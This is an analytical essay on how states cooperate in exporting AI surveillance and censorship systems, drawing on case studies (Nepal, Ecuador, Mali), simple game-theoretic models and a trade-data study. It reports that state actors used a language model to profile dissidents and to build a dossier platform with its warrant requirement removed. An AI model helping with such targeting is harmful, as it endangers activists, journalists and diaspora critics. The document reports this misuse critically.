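# How governments cooperate in spreading AI surveillance, and what that means for restraint, export controls and individual rights

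## Background: the technologies, the states involved and the assumption of rivalry

Governments often supply one another with surveillance technology, and both sides can gain. In 2013, Nepali police officers collected a truckload of Chinese police radios from Zhangmu, a Tibetan town across Nepal's northern border. The radios were part of a $5.5 million communications system that China gave to Nepal. A retired officer who made the trip told the Associated Press (*US tech enabled China's surveillance empire*) that Nepal had considered buying American equipment and had wanted it only for its two largest cities. The Chinese system was far cheaper, but China also wanted coverage near the border with Tibet. Nepal agreed, and the police installed the equipment in Sindhupalchowk, a district with a road that Tibetan refugees use. China later donated surveillance equipment and hosted training for hundreds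 of Nepali police.

Nepal's police got surveillance tools they could hardly have paid for, while China got a better-watched border and a promise from senior Nepali officials never to allow "anti-China activities" on their soil. Tibetans lost out, and the number fleeing to Nepal each year has fallen from thousands to single digits. The Tibetan government in exile attributes the drop to surveillance, tight border controls and Nepal's warmer relations with China. China's foreign ministry denies working with Nepal to surveil Tibetans and calls the charge a "sheer fabrication". The account of how the two sides settled the terms relies on one anonymous source, although the Associated Press also drew on thousands of Nepali procurement documents.

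The radios and cameras in Nepal are examples of control technology, meaning AI and related systems that a government uses to watch, identify, sort or constrain people. In AI safety, "control" usually means techniques for keeping an AI system under human direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with an AI system that may work exactly as designed, from misalignment, in which the system pursues goals that people did not intend. A face recognition network that finds a dissident for the secret police is being misused but is working correctly, so making it more reliable or more obedient would only leave the dissident worse off.

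### The main kinds of control technology

Face recognition software converts the features of a face into a mathematical "faceprint" and compares it with others. *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) distinguishes one-to-one matching, which checks that a bank customer, for example, is who they claim to be, from one-to-many matching, which compares one face with every record in a database. Police use one-to-many matching to identify strangers in a crowd. Related software estimates emotion, age or ethnicity from a face. Critics consider such software fundamentally inaccurate, yet China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2017 that call for the detection of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

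A safe city system is a package of cameras, recognition software and a command centre sold to a city or national police force. Ecuador has a national one, ECU 911, built by the Chinese state company CEIEC with equipment from Huawei. By 2021 it had more than 6,600 working cameras, according to Autonomia Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026). Officials denied at the time that the system could recognise faces, but technical reports confirmed that the hardware was ready for it. A buyer can therefore add facial recognition after the cameras are installed.

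Deep packet inspection uses equipment inside a network to examine internet traffic as it passes, so that the operator can log, slow or block it. National censorship systems depend on this technology. Tong and Cai (2025), in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, describe a leak of more than 600 gigabytes of documents showing that technology from a Chinese firm, Geedge Networks, is used in Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and Kazakhstan.

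Two other technologies, phone extraction and spyware, take data from the phone itself. Phone extraction requires an officer to have the device and connect it to a machine that copies its contents. Spyware takes the data secretly and usually from a distance. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) covers extraction from the phones of activists, journalists and migrants, and spyware cases in countries as different as Poland, Greece, Egypt, Mexico and the United States.

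Social media monitoring software collects posts and maps the connections between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that an Iranian security unit used Claude, the company's language model, to run such an analysis on 155,216 tweets and produce a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

Language models, the newest of these technologies, translate, score and summarise material that other systems have collected. A contractor in China, probably working for government clients, had Claude rate 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity and turn them into official briefings. In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. One component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number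 an officer enters. The consultant removed its warrant requirement, so officers can use it without one.

### What AI adds

Security services could collect more than they could read long before they had AI. Suppose a system costs F a year to run and covers n people, an analyst earns w, and one analyst can keep track of m people. The yearly cost per person watched is then

F/n + w/m

Cheaper cameras and storage reduce the first term. The second term was harder to reduce because people still had to watch the footage, read the posts and translate the letters. AI raises m, the number of people each analyst can follow. With invented figures, an analyst who earns $30,000 and follows 30 people costs $1,000 per person watched. If software lets the same analyst follow 3,000 people, the cost falls to $10 per person.

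*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes a "dramatic reduction" in the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance, citing earlier research rather than its own measurements. In one case Anthropic found, an operator in China covering religious affairs produced dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners, work that would normally occupy a team. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that AI is making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Anthropic can see accounts on its own service but not the payrolls of foreign ministries, so his assessment is better evidence of how the work has changed than of how much money governments save. Anthropic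 banned the accounts it found, but Mali's government went on to run its platform locally on other models.

### Suppliers, recipients and stated purposes

Many states use control technology, but few have leading firms that make it. Peterson and Hoffman name China, the United States, Israel, Russia, Japan, South Korea and several European countries as homes of major producers. These are supplier states, and the governments that acquire the systems are recipient states. The Associated Press counts at least 150 countries supplied by Chinese companies. A recipient can use suppliers from more than one geopolitical camp. Amnesty International's *Shadows of control* found that Chinese, European, Emirati, Canadian and American companies had all contributed to Pakistan's surveillance and censorship system.

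The users also do not divide neatly into democracies and autocracies. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found the same features that enable authoritarian practices under both types of regime, in varying combinations, although they had expected large differences. These features included the reuse of administrative records for policing and human oversight that users ignored. Six systems cannot show how common this is, and the researchers picked them partly because enough public information about them existed in English.

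The law still affects how governments use surveillance cameras. In 2017 Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras capable of face recognition. The local authorities do not use all the cameras' functions, because real-time face recognition is illegal in France. Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, has 335 Huawei cameras in a system that alerts the authorities to people on a wanted list. The military junta that took power in Myanmar removed the country's protections against warrantless surveillance.

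Governments mostly give ordinary policing reasons for using AI surveillance. Hong Kong's police switched on face recognition across their SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. The system's functions include monitoring crowds, reading licence plates and tracking suspects (CNA, *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*, 2026). In a statement to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the force cited crime, public order and national security, as well as finding children lost in large crowds and freeing officers for other duties. It promised to have a person review every match and to delete personal data within six months (Zhao, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, 2026). Border agencies use biometrics to catch people entering on false identities. Leaders in Latin America and Southeast Asia cite public safety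 and overworked police, but Peterson and Hoffman object that the authorities often leave "public security" undefined, which makes abuse easier.

Ecuador shows how hard it is to judge these claims. According to official statistics from January 2018, cited in AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911*, crime had fallen by 11.8% since ECU 911 was introduced. Police reforms and social programmes in the same years may also have reduced crime, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the cameras. From 2020 the country suffered an unprecedented wave of violence with the cameras in place. Autonomia Digital credits the system with better coordination in emergencies, but also reports that officials under President Rafael Correa used it to follow opposition figures and journalists. The New York Times found that the country's intelligence agencies had access to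 the footage, as TechNode reported in *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019).

*Cooperation Between Ecuador and China in Security Technologies* gives a more favourable account, drawing on interviews with people who were close to the project. It reports that Ecuadorian authorities led the design and adapted the technology to local needs, and it concludes that claims of an imported authoritarian model are unsubstantiated. That may well be right about the design, but it does not rule out misuse, since a government can plan its own system and then use it against its opponents. If anything, local leadership strengthens the case that Ecuador's government wanted the system it bought.

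### The assumption of rivalry

Most writing on AI and international politics assumes that one state's gain is another's loss. In a simple race model, two developers each decide how much time to spend on safety. Whoever spends less finishes sooner, and finishing first is worth a great deal, so both skimp on safety even though both would prefer a slower race. Arms-race analogies apply the same reasoning to armies. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski 2025) surveys the literature and cites Horowitz (2018) on the balance of power and Haner and colleagues (2019) on an arms race. The idea remains current, and Grey and Segerie list race dynamics first among their "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every other danger from AI more likely and more severe. Export controls on advanced chips rest on a similar premise, that keeping computing power from a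 rival is a gain in itself.

The assumption of rivalry is reasonable for weapons, because a better missile in one country makes its neighbour less safe. But a police camera in Kathmandu does not make Beijing less safe, and may make it safer. The people harmed are those being filmed, who have no part in the negotiation between governments.

Cooperation between states can spread the harm done by control technology, even though it is the natural remedy for rivalry. In a 2019 passage quoted by Natorski, Allan Dafoe hoped that multilateral organisations would give states a forum for developing cooperative norms on AI.

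The picture of two hostile camps also leaves out much of the industry's history. American companies "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state", according to an Associated Press investigation excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech firms enabled China's mass surveillance and repression according to investigation*. Uniview, which supplied the first phase of Kathmandu's safe city project in 2016, grew out of Hewlett-Packard's video surveillance business in China. Intel and Nvidia helped the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua add AI to their products until US sanctions ended those partnerships in 2019. Amazon still legally sells cloud services to both firms. It says it complies with US law and does not itself offer surveillance infrastructure.

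Rivalry persists despite this cooperation, and governments that share an interest in one transaction can remain wary of each other in the next. An enemy can make use of a camera network. Anthropic describes hackers, whom it connects with Russian espionage, stealing credentials from camera-streaming services to gain access to live feeds. A recipient also has some reason to worry about its supplier. ECU 911 runs on closed software that outsiders cannot audit and that Ecuador cannot easily replace.

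### Five ways in which interests coincide

Two or more governments have a shared state interest when each gains from the others having or using a control technology. Such interests arise in at least five ways: sales, aid in return for a service, pooling of data, help in reaching people abroad, and rules that exempt all the parties.

The simplest form of cooperation is a sale. After Ecuador defaulted in 2008, its usual lenders withdrew and Chinese banks replaced them. The $240 million for ECU 911, Ecuador's national emergency and surveillance network, probably came from a larger China Development Bank loan at about 7.2% interest. As security, Ecuador's state oil company agreed to sell PetroChina at least 72,000 barrels a day. Ecuador got the network, and China got interest, oil and orders for its firms.

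When a supplier gives aid, the recipient adjusts its conduct in return, as Nepal did with its radio coverage near the border and its pledges about Tibetan activism. Pooling records is more symmetrical. Under Prüm II, a European scheme for sharing police biometrics, forces let each other search their records, so every force gains when another's database grows. Peterson and Hoffman expected the scheme to involve millions of faces.

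It is harder for a government to reach people abroad on its own. Anthropic found a Chinese state security bureau using Claude to look up the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A government can gather such information from home, but to detain people or bring them back, it usually needs help from the authorities where they live. The Associated Press cites a post in which Tibet's Chinese-run authorities describe a "joint command mechanism" with Nepal, through which the two countries confer several times a month about border patrols and sending people back. Government efforts to silence or punish critics living abroad are known as transnational repression.

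Governments can also benefit jointly from rules. A national-security exemption excludes security, defence or intelligence uses from a law or treaty. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* uses Britain as its example and finds that even when the government regulates AI, it still exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules. In a treaty negotiation, every delegation may want the same exemption for its own agencies, in which case none has much reason to oppose it.

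## Why governments gain from each other's surveillance capacity

Two small games show why governments may want a treaty that limits weapons but not one that limits control technology. Their payoffs are invented for illustration.

### A race and a sale

In the race game, states A and B each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
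|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and so does B. Both build and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

A treaty can move them from 1 to 3, provided that each can find out whether the other is keeping it. Suppose that the two states face this choice every year, that each values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's, and that a state which discovers a breach builds from then on. Keeping the treaty is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 4 a year for the k years before discovery and 1 a year afterwards. Keeping the treaty is at least as good as cheating when

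δ^k ≥ 1/3

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the treaty holds if cheating would go unnoticed for up to ten years, but not for eleven. Inspections help by shortening the time it takes to detect cheating (k). *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) describes such agreements as "self-enforcing". Each party complies as long as it gains more from continuing the agreement than from breaking it, and the penalty for a breach is the loss of those future gains.

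In the transfer game, the supplier state and the recipient government decide whether a sale of control technology goes ahead, and the recipient country's residents have no say.

| | Supplier | Recipient government | Residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | 2 | 3 | −8 | −3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sale goes ahead because the two states together gain 5, even though everyone together loses 3. Under a treaty against such sales, the supplier would lose 2 and the recipient 3, so neither wants one. Verification would not help either, because a buyer and a seller who had both signed a ban under public pressure would each prefer that the inspectors found nothing, whereas each state in the race wants to catch the other cheating.

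In principle, the residents could pay the two governments slightly more than 5 to call off the sale, and all three parties would be better off. In practice, nobody can collect the money, most people do not know whether they will become targets, and a government paid not to watch could keep watching in secret.

*A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) models deals with the same structure, in which a donor gives aid and the recipient's leader makes a policy concession. In the model, these deals benefit the leaders on both sides and harm the recipient's citizens, but not the donor's. The recipient leader's willingness to concede depends on how easily that leader can compensate supporters. China's equipment for Nepal's police, given alongside promises about Tibetan activism, looks like a deal of this kind.

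Their result also suggests that the recipient government's payoff of 3 is what remains after it allows for any trouble the sale will cause it at home. Suppose that courts, elections or protests now force it to bear an additional share s of the residents' loss. Its payoff becomes 3 − 8s, so it turns the system down once s exceeds 3/8, even if the technology and the supplier stay the same.

### Penalties and other sellers

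Now suppose that the supplier faces a penalty of size c with probability p. The penalty could be a fine, a sanction or the loss of a contract elsewhere. The supplier's payoff from the sale falls to 2 − pc, so the penalty stops the sale only if

pc > 2

The penalty must exceed 20 if the authorities catch one sale in ten, but only 4 if they catch half. Better disclosure can therefore deter sales as effectively as heavier fines can.

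Even this condition understates the penalty needed if the price can change. The recipient gains 3 and can give some of that to the supplier by paying a higher price. If the two governments can bargain freely, the sale goes ahead unless the expected penalty exceeds their combined gain of 5. A penalty of 3 would stop a seller with fixed prices, but it might only raise the price for a government that badly wants the system.

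Someone also has to impose the penalty. In the race game, the injured party is a state, which can retaliate itself. The transfer game injures residents whose own government is the customer, so the penalty has to come from a third state, a court, or voters and legislators in the supplier's country, and each of these needs a reason to act.

Competition among sellers weakens penalties further. Suppose a second supplier offers an equally good system on the same terms. If one supplier refuses to sell, it gives up 2, the other collects 2, and the residents still lose 8. The residents avoid this loss only if every capable supplier refuses. If there are five suppliers and each independently refuses 80% of the time, all five refuse only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A supplier cartel, an agreement among the main suppliers to withhold a technology, would have to solve this problem.

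That conclusion depends on the rival system being equally good. If the replacement arrives two years late or misses half the faces, the refusal has spared residents some surveillance. Determining how often one supplier fully replaces another requires evidence about particular markets, which the game does not provide.

### Cooperation abroad as a way around opposition at home

Governments may gain from the act of cooperating as well as from the equipment they receive. In *The New Raison d'État as a Problem for Democracy in World Society*, the political scientist Klaus Dieter Wolf (1999) developed the idea that governments use international cooperation to gain influence at home and to overcome domestic opposition to policies they already favour. Raison d'état, or reason of state, is the old doctrine that the needs of the state can override ordinary law and morality. In Wolf's "new" version,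 a government works with other governments to become less constrained by its own society.

Moravcsik's *Why the European Union Strengthens the State* (1994) explains how this could work. In his model, domestic groups can veto the policies of an executive (a head of government or responsible minister) or punish it afterwards, but only if they have procedures for doing so and know enough to judge what it has done. International negotiation shifts four resources towards the executive: initiative, institutions, information and ideas.

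An interior minister who wants the police to search foreign face databases against parliament's wishes can set the agenda by negotiating with other interior ministers. Parliament then receives a finished agreement that it can accept or reject but hardly amend, because any change means reopening talks with every other government. Opponents also have to guess which terms the partners really insisted on, which the minister knows from the talks. Finally, the minister can defend the searches as an international commitment, which would not be possible with a purely national bill.

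When ministers on all sides do this, Moravcsik calls the result an "executive cartel", in which each strengthens the others' control at home. He also predicts that executives will sometimes accept limits on national sovereignty without any concession from the other side, because the limits free them from domestic opponents. Theories that treat a state as a single actor have trouble explaining this. Moravcsik examined four episodes in European integration, from the coal and steel community to the European Monetary System, and concluded that executives' increased domestic influence contributed importantly to the outcome each time.

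Koenig-Archibugi (2004) tested Wolf's thesis more directly. He derived from it one implication that he could check by comparing countries, then looked at how far European governments wanted to deepen the institutions of the European Union's common foreign and security policy. The findings supported the thesis: "collusive delegation", in which governments hand powers to a joint body partly to escape constraints at home, can be a significant factor in creating international arrangements.

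Escape from domestic opposition is one of several motives that could explain those governments' preferences. *Explaining government preferences for institutional change in EU foreign and security policy* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2004) compared the EU's fifteen member governments at the time and found that national power and collective identity had significant effects. The effect of ideas about sovereignty, as reflected in each country's constitution, was particularly notable. The evidence for the domestic opposition motive comes from foreign policy in a group of European democracies, and neither article tested it on surveillance.

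The evidence on surveillance itself consists of cases. In *Cross-national intelligence and national democracy*, Farrell (2014) argues that security agencies have formed cross-border alliances to weaken privacy protections at home. He quotes testimony to the European Parliament by Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor who leaked documents in 2013. In Snowden's example, Denmark gives the US National Security Agency (NSA) access to a cable on condition that it does not search for Danes, and Germany does the same on condition that it does not search for Germans. If both taps are on the same cable, the NSA can collect German communications in Denmark and Danish communications in Germany without breaking either condition.

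Each promise protects only the citizens of the country that obtained it, and only from searches of data tapped in that country. People in both countries therefore lose privacy, although both are democracies with strong privacy law. Farrell adds that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, gave advice and technical help to German and Swedish services that wanted looser legal limits. He regards this as legal but thinks it would unpleasantly surprise most German and Swedish voters. Snowden's testimony and the reporting Farrell relies on show how such an arrangement can work, but not how often agencies cooperate in order to loosen the rules, rather than to catch terrorists with looser rules as a welcome by-product.

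### Why human rights treaties lack reciprocity

If governments will not protect the residents in the transfer game out of self-interest, a human rights treaty in which A and B each promise not to spy on their own residents without a warrant would not be self-enforcing either. If A breaks the promise, B loses nothing, and B can retaliate in kind only by spying on its own residents, which does not harm A. A therefore gains from cheating now without losing anything later, at any value of δ, however patient the two governments are.

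Trade agreements are different because a breach hurts exporters in another country, whose government can retaliate with tariffs. This threat works best between equally powerful countries. Chad Bown, cited in Simmons's review, found that an imbalance of power between trading partners was one of the main factors behind open violations of trade rules. Armies have similar reasons to obey the laws of war, since an enemy can mistreat prisoners in return. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) finds that reciprocity is stronger when both warring parties have ratified the relevant treaty. Even so, compliance is mixed, and it is especially weak in the treatment of civilians.

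Human rights treaties have no such mechanism. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, argues that the harm from retaliation is "low to nonexistent", because a state's actions against its own citizens do not directly harm other states. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, grants that realists, who stress power and self-interest in international relations, were right that no state has a real interest in enforcing rights inside another.

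Control technology gives a supplier state a stake in how its neighbour treats dissidents, which is worse than indifference. An indifferent government gains nothing from that treatment, but a supplier in the transfer game receives a payoff of 2 from it and would be penalising its own customer if it enforced the treaty.

Hathaway's data are consistent with weak enforcement. She compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture, fair trials and civil liberties, and found that non-compliance was common. After controlling for factors such as war and economic development, she found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practices, and several whose ratification seemed to be associated with worse ones. Fully democratic countries were an exception, as there was some evidence that those that ratified had better practices. She warns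 that the treaties may not have caused the poor results, because abusive governments may be more inclined to ratify, or ratification may bring more of their abuses to light.

Other states could still reward good behaviour, even if they could not retaliate against bad behaviour. Simmons and Richard Nielsen looked for such rewards after countries ratified two major treaties, the Convention Against Torture and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They found virtually no evidence of extra investment, trade or aid, and little praise. None of the US State Department's 3,625 daily press briefings between 1991 and 2008 mentioned ratifications. These results cover only ratification, so they don't show whether governments reward actual improvements.

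Treaties may still influence a government through its own citizens. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argues that once a government ratifies a treaty, citizens can hold it to that public promise in court, in parliament or through protest. People will organise when the rights at stake are worth a lot to them and they have some chance of success. Citizens of stable democracies already have most of those rights, while citizens of stable autocracies have little chance of winning them. The effect should therefore be largest in countries between the two, where institutions are still changing, and her evidence is strongest there.

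She later tested one link in this argument with a survey experiment. Half the respondents read that the Convention Against Torture, which their country had ratified, outlawed psychological abuse of detainees, and the other half did not. Reading this raised support for following the rules, even at the expense of intelligence, from 56% to 67% among Americans and from 37% to 50% among Colombians. The respondents were students, academics and people at professional conferences, who may care more about treaties than most voters do.

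In the transfer game, domestic pressure of this kind raises s, the extra share of the residents' loss that the government has to bear, but doesn't change the supplier's 2. Raising s is hardest in the countries where residents most need it. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, cite growing evidence that rights treaties work best in stable or consolidating democracies and where civil society is strong, and may fail under the worst abusers. They and Simmons disagree about how well treaties work in stable democracies but agree about entrenched repression. Control technology could make this weakness worse, because a government that can map a protest movement's contacts can break up the movement before it gets to court.

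### Where the model is too simple

The residents' loss of 8 is probably the least realistic number in the transfer game. It is a net figure, the harm to residents minus what they gain from a police force that finds missing children and catches burglars, so the loss could be smaller or even be a gain. If residents lost less than 5, the sale would produce a gain overall. If they gained, there would be no conflict between them and the two governments. We can't tell from Ecuador's crime figures which case applies there.

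A net figure also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose that out of 100 residents, 90 each gain 0.1 from safer streets and 10 each lose 1.7 because the police use the cameras to follow them. The total is still −8, but the system would win a referendum by 90 votes to 10, so elections alone would not raise s very much in such a country. The sum also treats a jailed journalist and a prevented burglary as amounts of the same thing. Many defenders of individual rights would reject this, because they think the ten have a claim that no amount of safety for others can outweigh.

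The model also treats each government as one player. In *Of Privacy and Power*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied three disputes between the European Union and the United States, over airline passenger records, access to the SWIFT financial messaging system, and Snowden's revelations. They conclude that the real contest was between two transatlantic coalitions, one favouring security and the other liberty. Interior ministries and security agencies had allies across the Atlantic, as did privacy organisations, and the strength of the coalitions rose and fell.

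This finding partly supports the argument about executives. The payoff of 3 in the transfer game may go to an interior ministry, while a data protection authority in the same government counts the deal as a loss. On the supplier's side, a firm may take most of the profit while the foreign ministry bears the embarrassment. But deals are easier to stop when a government is divided. *Linkage Politics and Complex Governance in Transatlantic Surveillance* (2018), an earlier article by the same two scholars, emphasises that heads of state have more discretion to make and carry out agreements in some policy areas than in others. A minister who can exchange intelligence almost freely may need the legislature's consent if the same deal also covers commercial data.

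Finally, the two governments may have reasons to fear each other. For the recipient, one risk is reliance on closed software, as in Ecuador. The supplier may come to depend on the recipient's orders or intelligence, and its equipment may give a hostile service a way into its own networks. The buyer, or anyone who steals the tool from the buyer, could also use it against the supplier's diplomats and citizens.

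That last kind of fear can turn the sale back into a race. Suppose two supplier states each gain 2 from selling a tool and each lose x when the other sells it, because the other's customers use it against them. Each gets 2 − x if both sell and 0 if neither does. If x is 1, they are better off both selling, but if x is 3, both would prefer that neither sold. Each still gains 2 by selling, whatever the other does, so the second case has the same structure as the race game, and a verified treaty would again help both.

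The value of x depends on the technology. Spyware can take data from a minister's phone on another continent, so a supplier has good reason to worry about other suppliers' customers. A street camera in a distant city threatens the supplier far less, although hackers can sometimes get into the feed. Agreements to restrain supply should therefore be easier to reach for spyware than for safe city systems, even if the cameras watch many more people.

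## Sales of surveillance and censorship systems

Customs statistics have codes for lasers and steam turbines but none for artificial intelligence, so they don't show how much face recognition one country sells to another. Researchers count announcements of deals instead. Steven Feldstein made an early attempt for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) combined an index of AI surveillance in different countries with a bibliography of 1,300 references on governments' purchases from abroad, covering 75 importing countries. The project had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, and Feldstein offered the index only as a "snapshot". It can't show whether governments buy more when people protest, or whether Chinese firms have different customers from other sellers. Answering those questions requires the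 dates of deals and data on another kind of trade for comparison.

### Counting the deals

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and two other economists used Feldstein's references as the starting point for a larger database. They ran each source through software that picks out names and dates. Research assistants then checked whether the source described a real deal, and who had sold what to whom in which year. Only 313 of the 1,300 references passed this check.

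The economists then searched the website of every company in the Carnegie report, along with news about those companies, which brought the total to 1,377 deals. Because the report was meant to raise awareness of surveillance states, it might have concentrated on notorious firms, so they also looked for exports by the 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in Capital IQ, a financial database. In all, they found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

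China is the largest exporter by number of deals. Chinese firms made 250 of these deals, about 15% of the total, and American firms made 215, about 13%. The other 34 exporters account for more than 70%. China also made the most deals in smart city systems, the category that includes police camera networks, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

The database can include only publicly disclosed deals. If American firms were reluctant to announce sales to dictators, the data would overstate how willing Chinese firms are to make such sales by comparison. The economists found press releases about potentially embarrassing sales by firms from both countries, including an American sale to Kuwait and a Chinese one to Saudi Arabia. Their comparisons between China and the rest of the world also changed little when they excluded the United States. Neither check accounts for deals that both buyer and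 seller keep secret.

The count also includes sales to private companies, on the grounds that these often act as subcontractors or local intermediaries for a government. Some of the buyers may have nothing to do with the police. Very different sales each count as one deal. They include a Huawei safe city system in Laos, security equipment from the German company Bosch for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and Israeli software that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets.

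The economists have contract values for only about 5% of the deals. The median in that group is $22.5 million for Chinese sales and $21.5 million for all others. China's lead therefore doesn't seem to come from many small contracts, although the figures don't show how many cameras or licences the money bought.

The study is still a working paper. Kao's website lists the 2025 version as invited for resubmission to the American Economic Review, and it is not in the journal's *Forthcoming Articles*.

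### Who buys from whom

Strong democracies import more surveillance AI than other countries. Among the hundred largest economies, they made an average of 18.2 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for weak democracies and autocracies. A strong democracy here is a country with a Polity score, a standard rating of political systems, of 7 or more. Wealth explains part of the difference, since rich countries buy more of most things.

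Strong democracies made an average of 1.6 deals with Chinese firms and 2.4 with American ones. Weak democracies and autocracies leaned towards Chinese firms, averaging 2.2 deals with them and 0.8 with American ones, but nearly two-thirds of their deals were with firms from neither country.

China exports so much of everything that raw counts can't show whether it is especially strong in surveillance. The economists therefore compared AI with other advanced goods that customs records do cover, such as robots and genomic products. For each pair of countries and each technology, they recorded whether one country had sold any of it to the other. They adjusted for the size of both economies and the distance between them.

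The result is a gap between two gaps. Suppose, with invented figures, that other exporters sell robots and the like to 60 countries in every 100 but surveillance AI to only 20, a difference of −40. China sells the other goods to 60 countries as well, but sells surveillance AI to 67, a difference of +7. China's advantage is then

7 − (−40) = 47 points

China's estimated advantage is 47.4 percentage points, and controlling for trade agreements, shared borders, language, religion or legal systems barely changes it. The United States has the second-largest advantage, more than 10 points lower. The 47.4-point estimate doesn't mean that China has 47% more customers than its competitors. In the sample of large economies, Chinese firms sold surveillance AI to 83 countries and American firms to 57.

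"Other advanced goods" is a loose category here. The economists took a list of ten frontier technologies from the OECD and matched it to the 16 closest customs codes, which include steam turbines and radioactive materials. The comparison also mixes two kinds of record, because customs offices routinely register shipments, whereas surveillance deals are counted only if someone announces them. The economists reduce this problem by asking whether any trade took place rather than how much, but they can't remove it.

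The same method can test whether an exporter favours certain political systems. For China, the economists subtracted its sales of surveillance AI to strong democracies from its sales to autocracies and weak democracies, then subtracted the same difference for its other advanced exports. The table gives their main estimates. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

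| What the estimate measures | Estimate, in percentage points | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| China's advantage in surveillance AI over other exporters, relative to other advanced goods | 47.4 | 42 to 53 |
| Tilt of China's surveillance AI exports towards autocracies and weak democracies | 22.2 | 2 to 42 |
| The same tilt for the United States | −1.5 | −17 to 14 |
| Rise in an autocracy's or weak democracy's chance of a Chinese deal in a year of high unrest | 7.3 | −1 to 15 |
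| The same rise, allowing for each country's own trend | 9.4 | 0 to 19 |

The 47-point advantage is estimated precisely, but the 22-point tilt is uncertain and could be quite small. Two other findings support the tilt. Surveillance AI was the only one of the advanced technologies that China sold disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, and no other exporter had as large a tilt. When the economists replaced political system with 167 other characteristics of the importing countries, a few of them, such as a large labour force or high energy production, were also associated with large differences in purchases from China, but political system still had one of the strongest associations.

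The tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies is only 3.3 points when averaged over all exporting countries, most of which sell no surveillance AI.

### Purchases in years of unrest

The economists measured unrest using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. They counted 18.4 million events, using a broad definition that includes threats, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. In the table, "high unrest" means one standard deviation (a measure of how much unrest usually varies) above normal.

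Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Their purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest, which the economists read as a sign that unrest leads to purchases. The economists found no such pattern in these countries' imports of other advanced goods or of American surveillance AI. Strong democracies did not buy more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest.

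The statistical evidence is weaker than this list suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the basic estimate narrowly includes zero, and the interval for the version with country trends narrowly excludes it. The data are also yearly, so they can't show whether a contract came before or after a protest in the same year. The finding is more believable because arms imports from China follow a similar pattern. A government that faces a restless population and buys both weapons and cameras probably wants them for the same purpose.

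The team also compared elections in these countries in the years around 2006 and around 2020, using an index that covers harassment of the opposition, media bias, violence and the presence of monitors. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, elections deteriorated more in those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Strong democracies that bought from China showed no such decline.

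The economists treat this as a correlation. A ruler determined to stay in power may buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year without the cameras causing the harassment. Imports from the United States during unrest were associated with a decline of similar size, although that estimate is noisier. The buyer's intentions may matter more to the outcome than the seller's nationality.

The study's comparison of later transitions to democracy is too weak to build an argument on. Of the 21 countries that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported little. If those six transitions had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the heavy importers would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

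### Supplier push or recipient demand

Both governments gain in the transfer game described earlier, but the game doesn't show which of them initiates the transfer. One view is that China pushes its technology on other governments to gain influence or spread its own model of rule. Another is that governments that want to control their populations seek out the technology, and China happens to be the best supplier.

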